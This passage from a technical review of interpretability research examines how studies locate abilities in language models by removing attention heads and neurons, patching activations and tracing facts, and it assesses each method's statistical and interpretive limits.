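| 4 | C, E, F | 80% |

The simplest explanation is that removing D costs 40 points and the other heads do nothing. But four scores can't determine six effects, and other explanations also fit. For example, removing A, B, E or F might cost 20 points each, while removing C adds 40. That explanation needs effects with a total size of 120 points instead of 40. Lasso regression prefers the smaller total:

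$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here y contains the scores from the n runs, β₀ is the intact model's score, and Φ is a table with a 1 wherever a head was off and a 0 elsewhere. The first term measures how badly the estimated effects x reproduce the scores. The second penalises the sum of the effects' absolute sizes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

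The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, so it can miss two heads that each compensate when the other is removed. For GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs with about 20 heads turned off in each, so each head was off only about twice. The resulting lists are noisy, and on average only a third of their top five heads matched the top five found by removing heads one at a time. With 300 runs, about half matched.

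### The losses after removing five heads

Bair and colleagues searched for heads using 100 questions from each benchmark, then removed the top five and tested the model on the full benchmark. The losses are averages over three searches. The intact models' scores show how far each model's score could fall.

| Model | GSM8K intact | Points lost | Share of score lost | MBPP intact | Points lost | Share of score lost |
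|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2 | 6.9 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2 | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4 | 11.7 | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% | 53.6 | 49.0 | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% | 37.6 | 34.9 | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% | 36.0 | 36.0 | 100% |

The same removals lowered the average score on four general tests by only 0.2 to 3.7 points. The tests were HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC Challenge and BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. Some losses on single tests were larger. Without its five code heads, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 80.4% to 71.3% on HellaSwag. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and its MBPP score by 1.2 points, so the selected heads matter more than most.

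Setting a head's output to zero could exaggerate the head's importance. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output into a constant average and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, including the average that later layers may depend on, while mean ablation keeps the average. Losing the average explains little of the drop in mathematical performance, because Bair and colleagues still measured a loss of 36.3 points on GSM8K when they used mean ablation on Llama-3.1-8B.

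A more serious problem, as in the layer studies, is that GSM8K and MBPP require written answers and the general tests do not, so a head needed for any long answer would look specific to mathematics or code. There is good evidence against this explanation for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a set of short calculations that requires no written solution. Removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points.

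Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, together account for a 35-point loss on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already studied both and found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. Both heads are also in the middle of the model, where Shrestha and colleagues found layers that mattered for single-digit sums. Because such different methods agree, this is one of the best-supported results on where a model does arithmetic.

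The evidence is weaker in other models. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the heads found with GSM8K cut the GSM8K score by two thirds but lowered Arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so these heads seem to matter for some part of solving word problems other than arithmetic. The largest loss on GSM8K, in Qwen-2.5-7B, is also hard to interpret, because three of the five heads listed for that model are in the first layer and one is in the second, and heads in these layers often affect many tasks at once.

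For code, Bair and colleagues found that removing the heads selected with MBPP also lowered HumanEval scores by 15.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.7 for random heads. The scores fell by only about 4 points in the 3B model and 2 in the 1B model. The four search methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B had only one code head in common, L24H31. The losses in the Qwen models are much larger but, as in the layer studies, they may partly reflect broken syntax or formatting. Their detailed results do not include how removing the mathematics heads affected code, or how removing the code heads affected mathematics. This would be the most useful check because both tasks require long answers.

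For swearing, all four methods ranked L11H2 first in Llama-3.1-8B, and removing it cut the number of swear words in the model's answers by 82%. But the test had only 12 prompts, such as a request for words to filter from a website. The count would also fall if the model declined to answer or replaced letters with asterisks.

The earlier test of keeping only the selected heads showed that none of these sets can perform its task without most of the other heads. For example, the arithmetic heads attend to the two numbers, which is necessary for adding them, but other parts must still calculate the sum and output it. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that explaining a computation requires tracing the connections between parts, not just finding the parts that matter.

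### Universal heads

The searches also turned up a few heads whose removal damaged many abilities. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models. All are in the first or second layer, and in the Llama models they are among the last heads in that layer. These results show the effects of removing three of them from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Intact | Without L0H31 | Without L1H29 | Without L1H31 |
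|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 69.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| MBPP | 58.4 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| HumanEval | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 67.8 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP, it wrote a function that checks whether a number is prime, regardless of the task. On HumanEval, it produced only a string of backticks. Bair and colleagues conclude that universal heads support basic functions needed for coherent text and for answering questions. They suggest that L0H31, which attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, may help later heads direct their attention there when they have nothing useful to attend to.

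These heads may account for part of the damage from removing the first layers, which Lad and colleagues found ruined predictions in older models. "Universal" is a little too strong, however, since rhyming survived every removal. L1H31 is particularly easy to mistake for a mathematics head if only GSM8K and MMLU are tested, because removing it reduced the GSM8K score almost to zero but barely changed the MMLU score. Removing it also lowered the HellaSwag score, so its role is not limited to mathematics.

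Bair and colleagues filtered out universal heads before measuring the losses from removing task-specific heads. This selection partly explains why scores on general tests fell only slightly, so the small drop does not show that every head important for mathematics is specific to mathematics. A head with milder general effects could still pass the filter.

### A head needed for one question format

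In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found heads with a stranger pattern of effects. They were searching for heads that mattered for WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing a single head from the first layer reduced both WMDP and MMLU to about 25%, which is chance level:

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B intact | Without L0H14 | Llama-3.2-1B intact | Without L0H22 |
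|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 | 45.9 | 24.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 | 43.6 | 26.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.0 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 34.0 |

Another head in the 3B model's first layer, L0H16, had almost the same effect. These heads are unlikely to store knowledge, since each would have to hold everything the model knew about the 57 subjects in MMLU and the hazardous topics in WMDP. This is even less plausible because scores hardly changed on ARC Challenge, which also tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, in this case about science.

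The difference probably comes from how the tests present their options. In the usual versions of MMLU and WMDP, the prompt lists the answers by letter and the evaluator compares the likelihoods of the letters. In the usual version of ARC Challenge, the prompt omits the options and the evaluator compares the likelihoods of the full answers. Removing the head could leave the model's knowledge of the answer intact but prevent it from matching that answer to the right letter. The head's position supports this explanation, because a head in the first layer receives only the vectors for individual tokens, which don't yet carry information about the question as a whole.

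An attempt to remove dangerous knowledge by deleting L0H14 would look like a complete success if judged by WMDP alone, but the model might still explain the same chemistry when asked in ordinary language. A test with written answers could show whether it does.

Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads they selected for each WMDP subject lowered its score by only 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. These losses are too small to support their suggestion that larger models may have separate heads for specific areas of knowledge. The larger model may instead have several heads that can handle lettered options, so that removing one has little effect.

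### Do larger models localise more?

Bair and colleagues also conclude that capabilities are more localised in larger models, because removing five heads causes larger losses there, but their results do not show a consistent trend. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-3B lost 31.7 points, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 60.5 and Qwen-2.5-14B lost only 23.3. Among the Llama models, the loss rose between 1B and 3B but not between 3B and 8B. The 1B model scored only 32.9% before the heads were removed, so it could not have lost more than 32.9 points.

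As a share of the intact score, Llama's losses on GSM8K show the opposite trend, falling from 69% in the smallest model to 52% in the largest. On MBPP, the shares hardly change with size within either family. The one point in favour of the claim is that five heads are 1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B but 0.5% of those in Llama-3.1-8B, so a similar loss in the larger model comes from removing a smaller share of its heads.

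Qwen-2.5-14B's low scores before anything was removed make the comparison even less reliable. It scored below the 3B model on both GSM8K and MBPP, which suggests that the tests rejected many of its answers because of their format. Even without this problem, six models from two families would be few for a claim about scale.

### Heads whose removal raises scores

Some heads might hurt performance on a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for up to three heads whose removal would improve a score without further training. They used three models with about three billion weights each. For each task, they removed every head individually and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried removing all 165 pairs and triples of those ten. They chose the best set using one group of questions and tested it on another, so the gains are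 not just due to picking the luckiest result.

Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. Because each test has a limited number of questions, some of these gains could still be chance. If the intact model has accuracy p₁, the altered model has accuracy p₂, and the test has n questions, the standard error of the gain is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

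A gain of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence of an improvement. Applying the formula to the published accuracies gives the last column:

| Test and number of questions | Model | Intact | Heads removed | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 1,000 | SmolLM3 | 70.4% | 83.5% | 13.1 | 1.9 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 89.5% | 90.9% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0% | 74.3% | 6.3 | 2.0 |
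| BoolQ, 3,270 | SmolLM3 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.2% | 82.4% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag, 10,042 | SmolLM3 | 75.8% | 77.1% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 75.0% | 76.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| MBPP, 500 | SmolLM3 | 50.4% | 52.0% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.4% | 62.2% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 47.8% | 53.0% | 5.2 | 3.2 |

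Eight gains exceed two standard errors, including all those on BoolQ and HellaSwag and those of SmolLM3 and Llama on Arithmetic. None of the code gains do. This test is somewhat too strict, because both versions of a model answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question would usually give a smaller standard error. Llama solved 26 more of the 500 MBPP problems after the removal. In a question-by-question comparison, that gain would exceed two standard errors if fewer than about 170 results had changed, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which is quite possible. SmolLM3 solved only eight more, so its gain would exceed two standard errors only if fewer than 16 results had changed.

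Nguyen and colleagues offer a theory of how successful training could leave a harmful head in place. They imagine two tasks that share an input U. In task A, the right output is bV, so the model should ignore U. In task B the right output is aU + cW. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient, and it has to use the same coefficient w₀ for U in both tasks. With w₁ and w₂ as the coefficients for V and W, the average squared errors are

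$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1-b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0-a)^2 + (w_2-c)^2$$

The best compromise is w₀ = a/2, with w₁ = b and w₂ = c. If a is 2, then w₀ is 1 and each task has an error of 1. If one head provides all of w₀ and nothing else, removing it lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4. The model improves at A even though training had found the best compromise between the two tasks.

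The error depends only on the total across heads, so the theory also has to explain why a single head would carry the whole coefficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces this result in a model with three simplified heads and very small random starting weights. A head's contribution depends on four weights, and at first each grows at a rate set by the product of the other three. The head with the most favourable starting weights therefore outgrows the others, and in doing so removes the error that would have driven them to learn. Each input ends up with one of the three heads at random, so the probability that U's head carries neither V nor W is (2/3)², or 4/9.

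Nguyen and colleagues prove that helpful removals can arise without any failure in training, but acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that they arise this way in language models. Their simplified model has no information about which task an input comes from. A language model's input usually shows whether the task is a calculation or a reading question, so the model could process the same information differently in each. The theory also predicts that removing the head should worsen performance on another task, but they report only the effect on the target task.

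A simpler explanation for some gains may be that the removal changes how the model continues the text, without improving its ability to calculate. Naim and colleagues raised a GSM8K score by deleting a layer, but the gain disappeared when the prompt contained worked examples. Similarly, SmolLM3 might already have been able to do many of the calculations it initially got wrong, with the removed heads making it continue the text differently. Repeating the Arithmetic test with worked examples would help to check this.

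### Code and capability neurons

While these studies located abilities in heads, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) found in *Dissecting Language Models* that MLP neurons were usually more specialised than heads. They tried to remove models' ability to predict code while preserving their ability to predict other text. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mixed documents, with files from the code-sharing site GitHub filtered out.

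They ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to the two kinds of text. The importance of a neuron was its average absolute activation, and its score was a ratio:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{\mathrm{Importance}(\text{code}, n)}{\mathrm{Importance}(\text{other text}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6 and is removed before one that responds equally to both. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the top 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores, and repeated both steps until no neurons were left. Recalculating the scores partly accounts for self-repair.

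They also applied the method to what they call attention neurons, the individual entries in the vector that a head produces before the O matrix. To measure separation, they took the largest gap at any step between the drop in next-token accuracy on code and the drop on other text:

| Model | Gap after removing MLP neurons (points) | Gap after removing attention neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
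| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Removing whole heads separated the two abilities least well. In a further comparison on OPT-1.3B, which used a more lenient accuracy measure and left out the most common tokens, the gap was 65.6 points for MLP neurons, 37.6 for attention neurons and 15.1 for heads. The separation was never complete. In the larger OPT-6.7B, reducing code accuracy by about 80% also reduced accuracy on other text by about 20%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from ordinary text.

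Pythia is the exception, with almost identical results for MLP and attention neurons. Unlike the other three models, it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout in the MLP blocks makes the neurons there more specialised. They had expected the opposite, since a network trained with missing parts might learn to store everything several times. Only one model was trained without dropout, so some other difference between the models could equally explain the result.

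Some MLP neurons are as indispensable as the universal heads. When Pochinkov and Schoots used the method to make Llama-2-7B less toxic, two rounds that each removed 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons could reduce MMLU accuracy to 0% and raise perplexity above 100,000. This did not happen when they removed only attention neurons, so they suspect the method had removed a few critical MLP neurons.

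Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, also looked for abilities in MLP neurons, but they ranked neurons by influence instead of activity. Their method imagines raising a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps. At each step it calculates how sensitive the probability of the correct next token is to the neuron:

$$\mathrm{Score}(j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar a_j}{S}\sum_{n=0}^{S} \left.\frac{\partial P(\text{correct token})}{\partial a_j}\right|_{a_j = \frac{n}{S}\bar a_j}\right]$$

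Here ā is the neuron's actual activation, S = 19 is the number of steps, and the average is over all answer tokens in a dataset. Huang and colleagues call neurons with extreme scores capability neurons. They ran the method separately on each half of each dataset. For GSM8K on Llama-2-7B, the two resulting sets of capability neurons overlapped by 96.42% and contained 0.14% of the MLP neurons. For a code dataset, the overlap was 90.14%.

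This shows that the method gives stable results, but not that the neurons are specific to mathematics or code, because neurons that influence all text would also appear in both halves. Comparing the neurons found for mathematics with those found for movie reviews, another of their datasets, would be more informative.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to separating the task from the content. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt asked for the answer to a sum and the other asked for Python code to calculate it. On average, the two prompts in a pair shared 15.6% of the neurons found. The prompts for answers all had 7.3% of neurons in common, and the prompts for code all had 8.6% in common. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons correspond to what a set of prompts has in common. But the 15.6% is an average over pairs, while the other two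 figures are for neurons shared by 1,000 prompts, so they are not directly comparable. Some of the neurons shared by all the prompts for answers may also be shared by all the prompts for code.

Two studies also give reason to doubt the ranking itself. Huang and colleagues tested the earlier version of the method, which others had used to find neurons for individual facts. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the probability of the right answer in 72.4% of cases, but switching off random neurons lowered it in 82.6%. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tried the earlier method on 20 factual prompts and found that eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Switching off the top 20 for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 points. The paper concludes that these neurons influence which kind of word comes next without storing the fact. A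 capability neuron could likewise strongly influence answers to mathematics problems without doing any mathematics.

### Why the studies disagree about heads and neurons

The studies disagree partly because they examined different parts of the model. Bair and colleagues write that capabilities are localised in heads rather than individual neurons, but they removed only heads. Huang and colleagues scored only MLP neurons. Neither group could have found that the other kind of part was more specialised. Pochinkov and Schoots compared both, so their result is more relevant to this question, but their way of choosing parts puts heads at a disadvantage.

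Each head's score combined the scores of its attention neurons, so a few specialised neurons could have little effect on the score if most of the others were ordinary. A high score also requires a head to be more active on code than on other text, but the model may need a head for code even if that head is equally active elsewhere. For example, L15H13, which attends to the second number in a calculation, might be just as active on a recipe or a news report, and the ratio would then rank it low. The random removals found it because accuracy fell whenever it was missing.

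Which parts appear important also depends on how ability is measured. Next-token accuracy on code counts every token, including the spaces, line breaks and brackets that are among the most common tokens in Python. Removing many neurons that respond to such patterns can lower this accuracy considerably. Removing a head that retrieves one crucial number would hardly change it, because few tokens are affected, but a single wrong number can ruin a solution to a GSM8K problem. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether their method removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

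Differences between the models may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Pythia was trained without dropout, as large language models now usually are, so it is the closest of the four to the Llama and Qwen models. In Pythia, MLP neurons had no advantage over attention neurons. Whole heads still did worse, but that comparison is the most affected by combining the scores within a head. None of these studies did all three of the following: choose heads and MLP neurons by the damage their removal caused, remove the same number of weights of each kind from one model, and test the finished answers.

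## Tracing facts, answers and instructions by swapping activations

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. This gives better evidence of what information a part of the model carries than removing the part, which can show only that a task depends on it. Researchers have used activation patching to study how models recall facts, choose between lettered answers and respond to instructions.

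### One pair of prompts, one swapped vector

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) built pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. In one pair, both prompts list the entries "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asks for the value of the field "glyph" (correct answer "sigma") and the other asks for the value of "fruit" (correct answer "orange").

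The experimenter first runs the "fruit" prompt and saves the residual stream at the position of the requested field, after every layer. They then run the "glyph" prompt up to some layer, say layer 5, overwrite the vector at the same position with the one saved from layer 5, and let the remaining layers finish. If S is the prompt that supplies the vector, B the prompt that receives it and M the set of swapped positions, the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ becomes

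$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_i^{(\ell)}(S) & \text{if } i \in M \\ h_i^{(\ell)}(B) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model now answers "orange", the swap has changed the answer. Repeating this for every layer and many pairs of prompts gives the share of answers that change at each layer. The words that differ between the two prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the positions after them will not line up.

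A changed answer shows that the vector carried information about the requested field, and that later layers still used it from that position. It does not show that layer 5 computed anything, because swapping the vector before the first layer would also change the answer by replacing the word "glyph" with "fruit".

The result also depends on what the two prompts have in common. Both require the model to recognise a list, find an entry and reply in one word. The parts of the model that do this in the same way for both prompts have similar activations in both runs, so swapping those activations changes little, even if the model would fail without those parts. If the answer does not change, the information may never have been at that position, may already have moved to another one, or may have a second copy elsewhere in the model.

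### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied this idea to facts and called it causal tracing. Instead of using a second prompt with a different word, they added random noise to the vectors of the sentence's subject, then restored clean activations one place at a time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 with noise on the name. The tracing effect of the clean activation v at position t and layer ℓ is

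$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised name},\, v_{t,\ell}\text{ restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised name})$$

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, its effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the probability lost to the noise. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once (Hase and colleagues used five), so a peak at layer 6 indicates a small range of layers.

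Meng and colleagues found that MLP blocks had the strongest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. When they held the MLP blocks at their noised outputs, restoring the residual stream in early layers no longer helped, but restoring it in later layers still did. This suggests that the MLP blocks use the name to retrieve the fact, and that by the later layers the fact is already in the residual stream. The decisive token was not always the last one. For "Madame de Montesson" it was "Madame", and for some names no token stood out.

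*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the measurements on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and found a similar pattern. MLP blocks mattered at the last token of the name, and attention blocks mattered at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. Attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last token of the name, probably because the model was combining the name's tokens.

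### Why editing a fact does not confirm where it is

Meng and colleagues used their tracing result to choose where to edit the model. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the down matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer about a subject. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found the right place.

Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved:

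$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit a fact. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there (the correlation was −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing them within layers 4–9, the range that editing methods normally change, also worked.

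The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so nearly all of the 94.7% must come from the last layer's lower score. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But the high scores also show that an edit can override a fact at almost any layer, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored. This is probably because the edit adds a strong new signal to the residual stream, which later layers pass on wherever the original fact came from.

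Hase and colleagues also tried a form of editing closer to tracing, in which they left the noise on the subject and edited the model to produce the correct answer. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is, but not a guide to editing.

Later work mostly supports them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same weak relationship in additional models, and proposes choosing layers by their gradients for the old and new answers instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33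 in Dream. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other localisation methods, including one that disabled MLP blocks. The weak correlation in Dream therefore does not mean that tracing failed to find where recall happens.

The 0.98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues either, because it compares averages for different layers, whereas they asked whether a particular fact's trace predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. A layer range can be good for editing on average even if individual traces don't predict editing success. Some researchers still choose layers by averaged traces, as *Moir* (2026) does for six models. In that study, the peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

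### The same fact in different words

If a fact had one location, asking about it in different words should lead to the same place. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that a ranking method identifies as most important for a factual answer. For each fact, they found the neurons for several wordings of the question and calculated

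$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

If two wordings give ten neurons each and have two in common, the score is 2/18, or 0.11. In Llama-3-8B, 77% of facts fell below Chen and colleagues' consistency threshold under all three ranking methods they tried. Facts below the threshold averaged 0.03, and those above it averaged 0.16 to 0.19, which is still low.

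Chen and colleagues then set the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero. For consistent facts, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.04 for inconsistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

They propose that neurons are associated with a particular question rather than a fact, which they call query localisation, and that attention selects the neurons for each question. As evidence, suppressing the strongest attention scores lowered the activations of the neurons for the current question but had little effect on the neurons for other wordings of it.

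Some of the inconsistency may come from the ranking methods. All three are based on the technique that Huang and colleagues found to be no better than picking random neurons, so they could share its errors. Even on the original question, erasure scored only about 0.3. But causal tracing, which doesn't rank neurons, also provides evidence of inconsistency. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, a rewording moved the peak from layer 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, and a small change can move the peak of a nearly flat curve a long way.

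*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more systematic evidence by tracing rules in three forms: formulas, verbal descriptions and specific instances. In GPT-J, the effect peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for instances. Three newer models showed the same trend. A tracing result therefore describes how a model answers a certain kind of prompt, and may not apply to other prompts that draw on the same knowledge.

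### Multiple choice: finding the answer and naming its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model must determine which option is right and then produce its letter. These steps can fail separately. For example, removing one first-layer head reduced a small Llama model to chance accuracy on MMLU but not on ARC Challenge.

Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the second step in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option. The queries and keys of these heads partly represent an option's place in the list, such as "third item". This explanation only partly held when the options had random letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found that a small number of components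 select the letter and then raise its probability. Attention heads in the middle layers were important for the selection.

Both studies looked mainly at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) also looked at earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to identify the winning option from the residual stream, then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers could still identify the winning option's position, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes in late layers identified the new letter instead. The models therefore seem to find the winning option first and attach the letter later.

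Wong and colleagues then patched only the part of the residual stream that the probes used. They measured the effect on the score ℓ of the original answer's letter:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the score. Patching the winner's identity at the line break after the last option had almost no effect. The patch worked only at the very end of the prompt, so the model does not seem to use the earlier record of the winner, at least not in the form the probe detects.

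Signals attached to the individual options did affect the answer. Suppose option A is "white", the right answer, in the clean prompt, while in the corrupted prompt A is "grey" and B is "white". Copying the signal for "right option" from the clean A to the corrupted A gave a faithfulness of 0.75 in Llama and 0.38 in Qwen. Copying it from "white" in the clean prompt to "white" in the corrupted prompt did not help, and Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal is tied to the letter. But "white" is right in both prompts, so its signal should already be similar in each, and copying it would do little either way.

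In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found heads that could connect the options to the answer. They used questions that a model answered correctly until they added a passage arguing for a wrong option. They then copied the output of one head or MLP block at a time from the run without the passage into the run with it. In Llama-3, a single head, L17H24, restored much of the right answer's probability. A few middle-layer heads did the same in models from three other families, and MLP blocks contributed much less.

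These "decision heads" copy whichever option they attend to. Each option's tokens already carry a signal that identifies it, and what the head adds to the residual stream for an option matches its usual output for that answer with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Persuasion works mainly by moving the head's attention to the wrong option. Heads in shallower layers respond to keywords in the passage and change the signal that guides this attention.

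| Step | Where researchers found it | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking each option as right or wrong | Line break after the option; clearest from layer 12 (Llama) or 20 (Qwen) on | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B | Probe and patching (Wong and colleagues) |
| Recording which option won | Line break after the last option, middle layers | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B | Probe only; patching had almost no effect (Wong and colleagues) |
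| Copying the chosen option to the end of the prompt | L17H24 and a few other middle-layer heads | Llama-3 | Patching (Sun and colleagues) |
| Attending to the right letter | "Correct letter" heads | Chinchilla | Attention patterns and patching (Lieberum and colleagues) |

Wong and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues if the decision heads take their information directly from the options. The record of the winner after the last option could then be a by-product. Nobody has yet tested both steps in the same model.

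These results do not locate the knowledge behind the answer. Sun and colleagues compared prompts with the same question, so swapping MLP blocks that recalled the same fact in both runs would have had no effect. The finding that MLP blocks contribute little applies to persuasion, and it does not conflict with the evidence from causal tracing that they help to recall facts.

### Where an instruction takes effect

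Pola and Balasubramanian used their pairs of prompts to find how deep in a model the words of an instruction still matter. The tasks were to look up a field, name the person who had suggested going to a certain place, and give the first or last letter of a word. They also combined two tasks at a time, such as asking for the first letter of a field's value. They tested three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

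For each layer, they calculated the flip rate, the share of prompts for which swapping the instruction's key word changed the answer to the other prompt's answer. The rate was high in the early layers, then dropped to almost zero. To locate the drop, they fitted two flat lines to each curve and chose the break that minimized the squared error. They call the last layer before the break the onset, meaning the point where the model switches from reading the instruction to carrying it out.

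The onset varied with the task and the model, but adding a second step did not move it systematically deeper. In the 8B model, Pola and Balasubramanian also swapped the vector at the end of the prompt. This had almost no effect before the onset and more after it, as expected if the information moves from the key word to later positions. As a control, they swapped the vectors at words in the listed entries, which never changed the answer. This swap could not have had any effect, because the entries come before the instruction and a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so these vectors were identical in both runs.

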